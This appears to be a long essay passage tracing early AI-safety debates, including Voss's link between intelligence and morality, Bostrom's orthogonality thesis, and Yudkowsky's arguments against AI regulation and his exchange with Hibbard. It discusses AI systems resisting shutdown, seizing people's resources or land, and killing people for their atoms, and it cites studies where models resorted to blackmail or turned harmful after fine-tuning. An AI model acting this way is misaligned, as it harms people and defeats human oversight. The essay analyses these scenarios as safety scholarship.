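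Voss also has a low opinion of human reasoning, which he described to Intel's InTechnology podcast as "sort of an evolutionary afterthought". He has long linked intelligence with morality. The Lifeboat Foundation lists his essay "Improved Intelligence Yields Improved Morality". Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss on AI*, covered Rand, Friendly AI and the relation between intelligence and morality, and a month later Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]* returned to whether higher intelligence can make people moral. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe the belief in such a link as an unspoken assumption about AI, though Voss has stated it openly.

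In both podcast interviews, Voss also said that large language models could never become AGI, because they cannot update themselves as they work and need a human to direct them. Those remarks are less convincing now that agents built on such models carry out long tasks with little direction. His argument about ethics doesn't depend on his view of language models.

Voss's position differs from Rand's in two ways. Rand did not think that cleverer people were better people. She wrote that what matters ethically is whether a man makes the fullest use of his mind, not the degree of his ability, and she thought anyone could refuse to think. Robert Stadler, one of the villains of *Atlas Shrugged*, is a brilliant physicist. An AGI that could not choose to stop thinking might escape this problem, but Rand would have denied that its rationality was a virtue, because she thought a virtue had to be chosen.

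The other difference matters more for safety. Rand derived a being's values from that being's own life. Voss said that AGIs will not want to flourish themselves, and that the importance of human flourishing is "the given". An AGI that applied Rand's reasoning to itself would hold its own life as its ultimate value. Voss's AGI would work for others, which Rand would have condemned in a person as self-sacrifice. It would arrive at Objectivist rules for human society only because somebody had told it that human flourishing was the goal.

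The machine's safety would depend on that goal, which reasoning does not supply. Voss expects people to set an AGI's ultimate goals, after which it would work largely on its own. He also wants everyone to own a personal assistant that serves its owner's agenda and acts like "a little angel on your shoulder". These two roles conflict when the owner wants to do harm, because an assistant that serves his agenda will help him even where one that serves human flourishing would refuse.

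### Voss against Hall

Voss had argued about the source of machine morality long before language models existed. Around 2000, J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who wrote about nanotechnology, published the essay "Ethics for Machines". Hall thought that people have an instinct for learning moral rules, as they do for learning language, and that moral codes evolve because groups with good codes thrive. He wanted people to give machines consciences, and thought that if they could build machines morally better than themselves, they had a duty to do so.

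In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, Voss accused Hall of denying that morality can be derived rationally. He also objected that Hall condemned self-interest and overlooked the importance of high-level intelligence and consciousness to morality. He complained that Hall neither clearly defined nor justified his underlying goal, "group dynamism".

Both men hoped for machines that were better than people. Hall thought a designer had to build in a conscience or arrange the conditions for one to evolve, while Voss thought the designer mainly had to make the machine reason well. Hall's theory has a weakness as a guide to safety, because a code that helps a group of machines thrive need not protect anyone outside the group. Voss criticized Hall for assuming the goal of group dynamism without justifying it, but his own theory assumes the goal of human flourishing in the same way.

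### A trader that needs nothing

Rand named two great benefits of living among others, knowledge and trade. If an AGI did come to value its own existence, and reasoned about people as Rand thought a rational egoist should, Voss's forecasts suggest that neither benefit would be worth much to it. He imagines a machine that trains itself to the level of a cancer researcher with a doctorate and is then copied a million times, with the copies working day and night. He also imagines a $10,000 machine that could replace any desk worker, and he expects "massive, massive unemployment" because people would rarely offer better value. Rand advised a man who loses to a competitor to choose another line of work, but in Voss's future there may be no other work for him.

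The economic principle of comparative advantage gives a partial answer. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AGI can produce either 1,000 meals or 1,000 reports, and a person can produce either one meal or two reports. The AGI gives up one report for each meal it produces, and the person gives up two. If they trade at one and a half reports per meal, the person can write two reports and exchange them for one and a third meals, which is more than the one meal they could have produced in that hour. The AGI gains two-thirds of a report.

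However, the AGI gains very little from trade, and it has other options. If it could take the person's land and electricity and use them to run even a hundredth of another copy of itself, it would gain ten reports an hour, fifteen times what it gains by trading. Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than having nothing to do with each other, but not that it is better than robbery.

Rand thought that robbery defeats itself, mostly because robbers are parasites who depend on people who produce and ruin themselves when they ruin their victims. This is plausible for a gang or a dictatorship, but an AGI that made everything it needed would not be a parasite. It could take people's land once and then live by its own productive work. Fear of retaliation might still stop it, as long as people could fight back effectively, but they would then be relying on their own strength for safety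 rather than on the machine's rationality.

An Objectivist could reply that rights do not depend on usefulness. Rand wrote that every living human being is "an end in himself", and a rational person who claims rights for himself would contradict himself by denying them to others like him. This reply is weaker for a machine, which differs from humans in the respects that matter to Rand. She based human rights on what human beings need to live, and an AGI could accept every fact about those needs while having none of its own for people to respect.

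The problem is worse because Rand claimed harmony of interests only among rational people, and said that in a free society a rational man can avoid everyone else. If Voss is right that people reason poorly, a very rational machine might judge most of them irrational, and its interests could then conflict with theirs. Their safety would depend on the machine choosing to avoid them and not wanting the Earth for itself.

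### Whether goals follow from intelligence

Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" contains the best-known general argument against Voss's position. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A machine could use that skill to cure diseases or to count grains of sand, and getting better at prediction would not by itself give it a reason to switch goals.

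David Hume held that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want. Immanuel Kant held instead that a fully rational being would recognise moral duties and act on them. According to the summary *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, the philosopher David Chalmers saw that if Kant was right, people will be less able to control the values of a superintelligent machine, but those values will be better the more rational the machine is.

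Rand is closer to Kant than her contempt for him would suggest, since she thought reason can discover what one ought to value. But Bostrom's thesis could be true even if she and Kant were both right about reason. He allowed that there might be moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand and act on. A machine could still be superb at planning while lacking whatever else full rationality requires. It would be no less dangerous if people declined to call it rational.

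Evidence from human beings seems to favour Voss. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung (2024) begins with the thought that cleverer people should be better at moral reasoning, as at other reasoning, and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazism. Dung mentions Werner Heisenberg as a possible exception, but Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, are much clearer ones, because they were enthusiastic Nazis. The sample is also biased, since the Nazis persecuted many of Germany's best scientists and drove them abroad. And people at every level of intelligence share much the same emotions and need for company, so comparing clever people with less clever ones reveals little about a mind without these. Dung concludes that a superintelligence could have bad goals.

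Voss's main reply is that AGI will lack the emotions that make people cruel. This removes some motives for harm, such as jealousy and revenge, but his list of the emotions it will lack also includes love, which stops people from doing harm. His reply also leaves out motives that come from planning. A machine that wants to finish any long task has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it could not finish the task afterwards.

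Voss would do better to accept Bostrom's thesis that clever machines with terrible goals are possible, and point out that Bostrom's paper did not show that engineers are likely to build one. A machine that learned most of what it knows from people might also pick up their concerns. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on how engineers train the machine, whereas Voss originally claimed that reasoning well would be enough to make it moral.

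### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

As a teenager in the mid-1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky held a stronger form of Voss's belief. He was sure that a superintelligent machine would also be "super-ethical", so he thought it was urgent to build one and unnecessary to choose its goals. He later described how he lost this belief in blog posts from September 2008, including "That Tiny Note of Discord" and "My Naturalistic Awakening". He wrote them partly to teach readers how clever people fool themselves, so they are better evidence of which arguments he gave up than of why he had held them.

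By the late 1990s Yudkowsky had found a defence for the belief. He argued that if no goals are truly right, it makes no difference what anyone does, so one may as well plan for the case in which some are. In that case, a superintelligence would be better than people at finding out which goals are right, and would pursue them. In that last step, he wrongly assumed that a sound moral argument would move any mind that understood it.

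Around 2000, Yudkowsky began to think about how to give an AI a morality, at first as a precaution in case there was no objective right and wrong for it to find. This forced him to ask what would happen inside the machine. A simple planning program predicts the results of its possible actions and ranks them by some criterion. More intelligence makes the predictions more accurate but does not change the criterion. A programmer could also, in principle, write a program that represents any given moral argument correctly and then acts exactly as before. Yudkowsky revised his view gradually over the next few years before admitting that he had been wrong from the start. In an essay he drafted in 2006, he argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, since it could have other uses for their atoms, which is the same problem as the trader that needs nothing from anyone.

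Rand seems to have had little to do with either his early belief or his loss of it. His early machines were supposed to serve whatever was objectively right, even at humanity's expense, which is far from rational self-interest. When he wrote about her at length, in "Guardians of Ayn Rand" in December 2007, he did not discuss the robot or her derivation of ethics. He objected that her followers had turned her ideas into a closed system. She had admired science and industry, which progress because each generation surpasses the last, but the movement treated her philosophy as finished. He also criticised her for writing about rationality without knowing Bayesian probability theory or the experimental research on biased judgement. He acknowledged that much of this came too late for her, and thought that was a good reason for anyone in 2007 to go further than she had.

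His criticism is also a problem for Voss. If standards of reasoning improve, a machine far more rational than Rand might find mistakes in her principles, and there is no particular reason to expect it to confirm them.

### How capable models have behaved

Researchers can now test part of this dispute on language models, and the results of 2025 and 2026 favour Bostrom over Voss. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly above that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column, so capable models can reason well about morality. But after Betley and colleagues (2025), in "Emergent Misalignment", trained the same model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, it gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave none, and the extra training had not made it much less intelligent.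 Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (2025) tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from every developer sometimes resorted to acts such as blackmail, in some cases after noting that the act was wrong. The situations were contrived, and developers have since trained newer models to do better on such tests, but improvement from training is not evidence that greater intelligence makes models more moral. "The Hot Mess of AI" (2026) complicates both positions, because it found that the longer models reasoned, the more their failures came from inconsistency rather than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In several experiments, larger models were also less consistent.

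## Why did the first writings on Friendly AI reject regulation?

By 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky believed that a badly designed AI could kill everyone, but he still opposed any ban on AI development and any law on how developers should make their machines safe. He had held this position since at least September 1999, when he signed his messages to the Extropians list "Voting for Libertarians", and he gave his reasons in three documents over less than two years. Some of these reasons depend on his politics, but others are claims about technology or rival countries that a socialist could also accept.

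The documents show only what Yudkowsky thought at the time. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name.

### The dispute over banning nanotechnology

The argument began when Edwin Evans asked the Extropians whether governments could ban the molecular assemblers that Drexler had forecast. He thought that a ban might work because developing them would take so much money and organisation, and that it would get harder to impose later. Another member, who called himself den Otter, had published principles under which people would monitor research on conscious AI and curb it if necessary.

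Yudkowsky had a motive to support Evans, because he feared nanotechnology and expected it to cause a short global war. But Yudkowsky (1999), in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, suggested that people who wanted superhuman intelligence should agree not to suppress one another's technologies. Otherwise, he argued, futurists who feared different technologies would be too busy sabotaging each other to prevent a disaster. He also argued that a ban would leave nanotechnology to Iraq instead of the United States, and that a ban on AI would drive projects into secrecy, where the public could not supervise them or correct their errors. He expected politicians to regulate other technologies as well, so that anyone who pushed for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill".

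At this stage his rule was more like a truce than a moral principle. He warned in this message that if den Otter's side got AI regulated, he might have no choice but to push for regulation of nanotechnology in return, and he did not claim that researchers had a right to be left alone.

Den Otter replied that people could curb AI without government bans, and that he expected people to break or evade such laws anyway. In a second reply, he proposed talking scientists out of dangerous research and holding the technology back for as long as possible. If even "the harshest psychological warfare" failed to persuade someone, he wrote, "more drastic measures" might be needed. So an Extropian could doubt that laws would work and still want to slow AI research.

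Den Otter also pointed out that governments had usefully limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky conceded this and narrowed his rule. He now opposed only attempts to suppress the *creation* of a technology, and was "fully in favor" of suppressing its *proliferation*. He wanted Zyvex, an American nanotechnology company, to conquer the world as soon as it had working nanotechnology, so that nobody else could get the technology.

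This was a strange proposal from someone who voted for Libertarians, since world conquest uses far more force than any licensing law. Yudkowsky defended it the next day. He wrote that libertarian arrangements are stable when everyone keeps the capacity for violence and gangs up on whoever starts using it. But with nanotechnology, the first attacker might wipe out everyone else, leaving nobody to retaliate.

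This reasoning applies equally to AI. If one project's machine could overpower everyone, it would be too late to act once the machine started using force. Yudkowsky used the argument to justify controlling nanotechnology after somebody had built it, but not to justify controlling AI projects beforehand.

### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky (2000) soon made the truce part of a creed for people working to create superhuman intelligence, *The Singularitarian Principles*. He wrote that the movement descended from "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which in turn came from libertarian science fiction. He added that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument" and gave four reasons for the truce, which he now called Nonsuppression. On 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced the first draft of his long work on AI safety. He last revised the *Principles*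 the next day, so he held both sets of ideas at once.

Rand's ideas contributed little to this rejection of regulation. Yudkowsky called Objectivists who disapproved of enjoying charity "loony", and thought the selfish philosophies popular among transhumanists were partly an overreaction to Communism. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls being annoyed as a teenager by Randian themes in science fiction.

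Two of Yudkowsky's four grounds repeated the thread's points about rogue states and spreading regulation. He summed up the point about rogue states by adapting a gun-rights slogan: "When ultratechnology is outlawed, only outlaws will have ultratechnology." For a third, he compared futurists to the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. He thought that for every futurist who loved AI and hated nanotechnology, there was probably another with the opposite tastes. Each might gain by getting the other's favoured technology banned, but if both tried, they would leave the future to organisations with less foresight.

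The comparison works only for people who would rather have both technologies than neither. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone prefers neither, so they lose nothing by refusing the truce. Den Otter had already said this about his own position, arguing that mutual sabotage would probably get everyone killed, "but so would letting you do your AI thing". The truce also left out non-futurists, even though they would die too if it failed.

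The fourth reason was ethical. Yudkowsky argued that people cannot trust themselves to know which technologies to stop, and that steering the future by suppression is like steering a car "by shooting out the tires". For all he knew, AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide. This is an equally good reason for humility in people who want to suppress a technology and in people who plan to build a machine that will decide humanity's future.

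He ended the principle by applying the libertarian rule about force to research, a qualification he borrowed from anarcho-capitalism. He opposed *starting* suppression, by which he meant coercing competitors or trying to crush them. If a project deliberately moved against you, you could oppose it directly.

The rule against initiating force does not settle whether AI law is legitimate, even for a libertarian. If a man stores dynamite in a block of flats, his neighbours may reasonably think he has wronged them even though nothing has exploded. Someone who counts a serious risk of death as a kind of force could regard a reckless AI project in the same way, and a safety law as a response to that force. Yudkowsky did not say how much risk would count as force.

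He also objected to delay because it would mean many living people would die of old age. He said all four of his grandparents were still living and he wanted them to stay alive.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) advised supporters to oppose AI regulation, and to evade it if it passed. It said the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China, or go underground, with contributors hiding their identities and sending in encrypted code. In September 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he was not very enthusiastic about trusting the competence of whoever built the first AI, but that coercion would only make things worse. He added, "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope".

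### The policy chapter of Creating Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the fullest version of the case against regulation. Most of this near-book-length work is about how to design an AI's goals, but the last chapter is about policy. There Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment, and a plus sign beside "selective support", which means speeding up the technology one prefers.

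Yudkowsky began by asking readers to compare risks, since trying to avoid every risk can be the most dangerous choice. Suppose one policy carries a 20% risk of extinction, while another has a 5% chance of removing the risk and a 95% chance of leaving a 90% risk. The second policy's total risk is 85.5%, though it may feel better because it offers a chance of no risk. He thought relinquishment was a policy of the second kind.

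His main objection to regulation was that legislators would choose the wrong rules. He had heard many proposals for compulsory safety features, and every one involved something "unbreakable" or "absolute", like the laws built into Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. He believed such features would fail in a machine that could rewrite itself, because once it stopped wanting to be Friendly, the programmers had already lost. Legislators might also forbid features he considered essential. For example, he wanted an AI to treat its programmers' statements as evidence of what they were trying to say, so that it could correct their mistakes, but someone who thought of AI as a prisoner would see this as a loophole.

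He also wrote that regulation would replace free argument with political influence while the theory of Friendliness was still improving. He thought that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" worked badly as a social process, especially once a second person made the same demand.

Yudkowsky's main argument against relinquishment was that nobody could enforce it. Joy had written that "we" should give up certain technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to be a "we", and that agreeing to give up AI would be harder than ending world hunger. He wanted to see every country give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe that anyone could stop the progress of computing. He also argued that even a failed campaign for relinquishment would do harm, because a public that feared all AI would be less willing to listen to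 people who wanted to make it safe.

Yudkowsky then argued that people kept proposing relinquishment anyway because they wanted to do something, even something harmful, and flinched from unpleasant possibilities. This may be true of some of them, but their motives have no bearing on whether relinquishment would work. Fifteen years later, when a journalist called the Singularity an escapist fantasy, he himself objected that one cannot forecast facts by "psychoanalyzing people".

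Selective support could start with one donor helping one project, without waiting for a majority of legislators to pass a law. The Singularity Institute followed this strategy by starting its own project and trying to persuade others to adopt Friendly AI. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) later faulted the chapter for neglecting the political process.

### Which arguments need libertarian premises?

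The three documents contain fourteen distinguishable arguments:

| Argument | Where | Kind | Needs libertarian premises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should start suppressing others' work | Thread, Principles | Libertarian | Yes |
| A bright idea should not give anyone power over others | Creating Friendly AI | Libertarian | Partly |
| One ban leads to many | Thread, Principles | Libertarian | Partly |
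| Legislators and committees would impose bad theories | Creating Friendly AI | Libertarian | Partly |
| Politics would stop the theory improving | Creating Friendly AI | Libertarian | Partly |
| Nobody knows enough to choose what to suppress | Principles | Libertarian | Partly |
| No court could verify that an AI is Friendly | Creating Friendly AI | Technical | No |
| Bans give the lead to outlaws and rogue states | All three | Strategic | No |
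| Bans drive research into secrecy | All three | Strategic | No |
| Futurists would sabotage one another | Thread, Principles | Strategic | No |
| AI should arrive before nanotechnology | Principles, Creating Friendly AI | Strategic | No |
| Delay makes AI easier to build, but not Friendliness | Creating Friendly AI | Strategic | No |
| Delay lets people die of old age | Principles | Strategic | No |
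| Support works without a majority | Creating Friendly AI | Strategic | No |

The arguments marked "partly" depend on the premise that governments judge badly. A social democrat could believe that the United States Congress would have judged a particular AI bill badly in 2001, but would want evidence about that case. A libertarian is more likely to assume from the start that governments judge badly.

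Eight of the fourteen don't depend on libertarian premises, so someone with different politics could have reached much the same policy from the same beliefs about technology, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

### Faster computers and rogue developers

The strongest strategic argument concerns computing power. Yudkowsky reasoned that more powerful computers would let less clever people build an AI, but would not supply the understanding needed to make it Friendly. In 2001 only exceptionally able people could hope to build an AI, and he expected them to be able to make it Friendly too. If they stopped while chips kept improving, AI would come within reach of rogue nations, then smaller groups, then "a lone hacker in a basement", and eventually somebody might create one by accident.

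If Yudkowsky's premises are right, a ban on AI research that does not restrict chips makes the danger worse. But his argument depends on the delay bringing no progress on Friendliness. Suppose AI is ten years away at full speed and a workable theory of Friendliness is fifteen. AI would then arrive five years too early, and a ban that delayed everyone by six years would be very valuable, as long as safety research continued and no outlaw finished first. Yudkowsky did not expect such a gap, because he thought Friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI. Researchers still have no reliable method a quarter of a century later, so his estimate was probably much too low.

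The argument also assumes that outlaws can hide. In the 1999 thread, Robert Bradbury argued that governments can control uranium mines and rocket launchers because they are large, expensive and easy to see, whereas nanotechnology would need little space or material. He had heard of a couple of scientists in Moscow who put together an atomic force microscope, a tool for working with single atoms, during Russia's financial collapse. He concluded that basement operations were highly probable.

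People disagreed about which side of this line AI fell on. The overview *regulation and ai risk* recounts that McGinnis argued in 2010 that people could do AGI research in a garage, whereas Scherer argued in 2015 that the growing role of governments and large corporations might make it possible to regulate AI. Scherer's view fits later events better, because companies train the most capable models on huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres too large to hide in a basement. By Bradbury's test, building a leading model is now more like enriching uranium. Yudkowsky may still be right in the long run, since the cost of matching any given model falls over time, but a law that worked for ten years could still be useful.

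His argument that AI must arrive before nanotechnology depended on when he expected each to be developed. In *The Plan to Singularity* he wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology might be able to destroy humanity soon afterwards. He admitted that both technologies might develop more slowly, and they did. The assemblers he feared still do not exist, so delaying AI by a decade would not have let nanotechnology arrive first, though he could not have known that in 2001.

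However, anyone who wants AI to arrive before nanotechnology can try to speed up AI or slow down nanotechnology. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky asked why he hadn't simplified his life by trying to delay nanotechnology, and gave Nonsuppression as his answer. Wanting AI to come first gave him no reason to use only one method, so his objections to suppression, including the libertarian ones, affected his policy even here.

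### What a court can check

Yudkowsky's technical argument begins with a rule that would work. The Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology recommended that self-replicating devices encrypt their blueprints, so that any copying error would scramble the instructions. An inspector could check that fairly easily and, with more trouble, could check whether an AI project had included certain features in its design. But Yudkowsky saw no way to check whether the programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained the AI's goals to it.

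Yudkowsky compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that people can understand and change separately. A programmer who didn't grasp the idea would write code that only looked modular. He concluded that no law could both guarantee a Friendly AI and be objectively enforceable in court.

He was probably right, but laws seldom have to guarantee a result. Drink-driving limits save lives even though plenty of sober people drive badly, and police can enforce them by measuring the alcohol in a driver's breath. AI laws can work in the same way. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A court can find out whether a company reported an incident without knowing whether its model is Friendly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident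 Reporting* describes the duty as a useful way to keep regulators informed but warns that its scope is legally uncertain, so even a duty that courts can check is hard to draft.

Incident reports help only if small accidents come before large ones. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger in the hard takeoff he expected, because the first serious accident might be impossible to recover from. A slow takeoff would give companies more to report and regulators more time to respond.

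The technical argument is also a problem for Yudkowsky's own policy. If a court with expert witnesses cannot tell whether an AI is Friendly, donors, journalists and rival researchers often cannot either. He preferred informal pressure because people could use their own judgement about a project, but they need something observable to base it on. Someone convinced that nobody can verify safety might reasonably want to stop AI altogether. Yudkowsky avoided that conclusion only because he thought stopping was impossible, so his case against regulation depended heavily on his case against relinquishment.

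### Committees and the brightest researchers

The best of the broadly libertarian arguments is about who is competent to decide. Yudkowsky expected the smartest researchers to have the most advanced projects, and trusted them more than a committee of "elderly but distinguished scientists". He accepted that a review board no better than the average project could still help if at least one leading project was worse than the board, but he worried about the damage the board would do to all the others.

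Whether regulation improves the odds of a Friendly AI depends on which projects it binds. Suppose five projects are equally likely to finish first. Four have a 60% chance of making their AI Friendly, and the fifth has a 20% chance, for an average of 52%. A board has a theory that works 40% of the time. If it imposes this theory on all five projects, the average falls to 40%. If it imposes the theory only on the fifth, the average rises to 56%. The board therefore needs to recognise which projects understand the problem better than it does, which is hard for the less competent party. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against regulators who prescribe one design, but much weaker against those who set a minimum and let developers exceed it.

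Yudkowsky also assumed that people with more talent for building AI tend to care more about its safety. He thought this connection would weaken as computers improved, because less able people could then succeed. With enough computing power, he wrote, it would fail completely. Developers could evolve AIs by trial and error instead of designing them, and making them Friendly would become the most demanding part of the work. Any project that "cheated" by skipping it would finish first. Humanity might survive ten leading projects in that situation, he wrote, "but not a hundred".

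Each project gains by cutting corners, and everyone is worse off if one of them does. People usually want a law for this kind of problem. Yudkowsky answered that one would "simply have to hope" that all the competent projects chose Friendliness. He argued elsewhere that a law would be unenforceable, but a writer less hostile to regulation would probably have looked harder for a way to enforce one before relying on hope.

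### How the hostility came first

Yudkowsky later described the origins of this hostility in *Raised in Technophilia*, one of his autobiographical posts from 2008. He recalled his father saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. His memory seems accurate, because he had used the same example in the *Principles* eight years earlier. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technology against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He grew up dividing people into scientists and engineers, who had raised living standards, and those who had opposed vaccines, anaesthetics and steam engines. Regulators who claimed to be between the two groups seemed to him to either want applause or secretly want to destroy the technology.

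As a result he was "allergized" against anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits. He says this attitude first weakened in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about defences against nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts talked of impregnable walls of diamond, and he pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon. He then noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth might be at stake, and not just individual lives. He writes that he had managed never to see this before, rather than seeing it and rejecting it, and at the time he blamed his attachment to the benefits he expected from technology. His dislike of regulators also made it harder for him to change course, because any change felt like joining the people who posed as wise moderates.

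He still meant to build AI as fast as possible, "but now, with a different reason", which was to beat nanotechnology. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates his full realisation of his mistake to 2003, two years after he wrote the policy chapter.

This account makes it harder to judge his motives from his arguments. Most of the arguments don't depend on libertarian premises, but he may have adopted some because they supported a policy he already favoured. They could still be right, and the one about computing power deserves an answer whatever led him to it. He also kept part of his old attitude. In 2008 he still cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year and caused at least 20,000 to 120,000, and he thought his childhood picture of the "Bad Guys" had been roughly right.

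Goertzel gives a more personal explanation, based on Yudkowsky's childhood. In his account, Yudkowsky suffered from a strange lack of energy after the seventh grade, his parents' attempts to help failed, and he partly recovered only after they let him run his own life. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky thought that governments fail in the same way as well-meaning parents. Yudkowsky's own account in *My Childhood Death Spiral* partly supports this. He remembers his parents saying "We know better because we have more experience", but he says the experience taught him the importance of intelligence, and he does not mention the state. Only Goertzel reports the political lesson, although it fits the *Principles*, where Yudkowsky refused to claim that he knew better than the people developing dangerous technologies.

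Yudkowsky's politics later became less strictly libertarian, but his view of AI law changed more slowly. In a 2016 interview with the journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said he was "not an absolute libertarian" and accepted some safety nets. Imagining himself as king of the world, he proposed a secretive research project on an island, with salaries to match those of top hedge funds. Even then, he could think of no reasonable law that would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers, though he would later call for a worldwide halt.

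## What happened when Bill Hibbard proposed a law for safe AI in 2003?

On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard posted his critique of Yudkowsky's work to SL4 and to Goertzel's AGI list, and the two men argued about it for three weeks. Hibbard thought the Singularity would change who held power, and that powerful people would anticipate this. He argued that a lone researcher might have the breakthrough idea, but the most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" that only wealthy organisations could afford. Those organisations would get the idea because researchers publish their work, sell it or do it for hire, and a government could also seize it. A corporation would then build an AI that valued profit, and a government would build one that valued political and military power. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement, with a regulator to monitor developers, could force them to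 protect everyone else.

He also thought Yudkowsky's guidelines would be easy to abuse. They relied on words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them, so a company could choose definitions that suited it.

### Error or conflict of interest

In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that fairly represented humanity. Anyone who tried to build an AI for profit without this knowledge would get a machine that served nobody, including its owners. He therefore described fights over an AI's values as fights over "who gets to commit suicide".

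This argument shows that a skilled developer could build a fair AI, but not that he would choose to. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean". But a skilled engineer's employer may see things differently. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not for sale at any price, but this did not address Hibbard's worry about everyone else.

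He then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all. Hibbard answered each one on 11 May:

| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term", and intelligence includes understanding long-term effects |
| An AI's power depends on its computers, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will learn the essential ones |
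| There will be no self-improving seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI | He had never said so |
| Giving an AI a morality is easy | He had never said so |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | People already expect officials to do this for nuclear power |
| Society and developers will have conflicts of interest that officials can understand, and these matter more than the developers' greater competence | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

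Hibbard's comparison with nuclear power was weaker than he thought. Inspectors know how a safe reactor behaves and can measure its temperature and radiation, but nobody in 2003 knew what to measure in an AI. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no full specification of a Friendly AI either, and called this "alarming". He said he couldn't write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written them themselves.

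On 14 May another list member, Durant Schoon (2003), defended Yudkowsky's approach. He wanted an AI that understood why its values were good, so that it could reconstruct them if somebody tampered with them. Hibbard replied two days later that values can only come from other values. An AI that judges some values better than others must already have a standard, and he wanted the public to know what that standard was. He thought the institute was so afraid of defining its AI's basic goal wrongly that it had left the goal vague, and that powerful people would exploit the vagueness.

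### How long the public would have to react

On 23 May Goertzel suggested that people were really disagreeing about how fast AI would take off. He wrote that a soft takeoff would leave time for government regulation and careful peer review, and that Hibbard was exploring those possibilities. He thought much of what the Singularity Institute said applied better to a hard takeoff. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

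Hibbard largely accepted this description on 26 May. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away and the Singularity to follow years or decades later. He thought no current research was making real progress on connecting words to sensory experience, such as linking the word "horse" to how a horse looks, sounds and smells. He also thought a very intelligent machine would need long experience to become wise. So Yudkowsky had been partly right about the third assumption, though Hibbard had objected to it.

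Hibbard expected people to have time to become frightened and elect politicians who would act. He thought they would reject unregulated AI, just as they would reject unregulated nuclear power. He considered a ban impossible because people would want the benefits of AI and outlaws would build it anyway. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, but gave little support for such an extreme figure beyond the selfish motives of powerful institutions.

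He also answered Yudkowsky's argument that a law would hold back honest developers and help outlaws. He argued that an outlaw project would have to hide its computers, network connections and expert staff, whereas a government could fund a legal project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem", and hoped that democracies would be richer and finish first.

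Hibbard did not want to regulate the AI research of 2003. He wrote that rules would be "counter-productive" while nobody had built anything close to real intelligence. He and Yudkowsky agreed that governments should leave existing projects alone, but disagreed about what to do after a breakthrough.

### The draft of 29 May

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said every advocate of AI regulation had so far failed to do this. It was a fair request, and many later advocates would have struggled with it too. The overview *regulation and ai risk* describes several pro-regulation authors as vague on the details.

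Hibbard replied on 29 May with a one-sentence rule. It required any learning machine that could perform at least N mathematical operations per second to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. A reinforcement value is a learning machine's measure of success, and the machine repeats behaviour that increases it. Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10^15, or a million billion. He wanted a number high enough to exempt ordinary computing and low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person.

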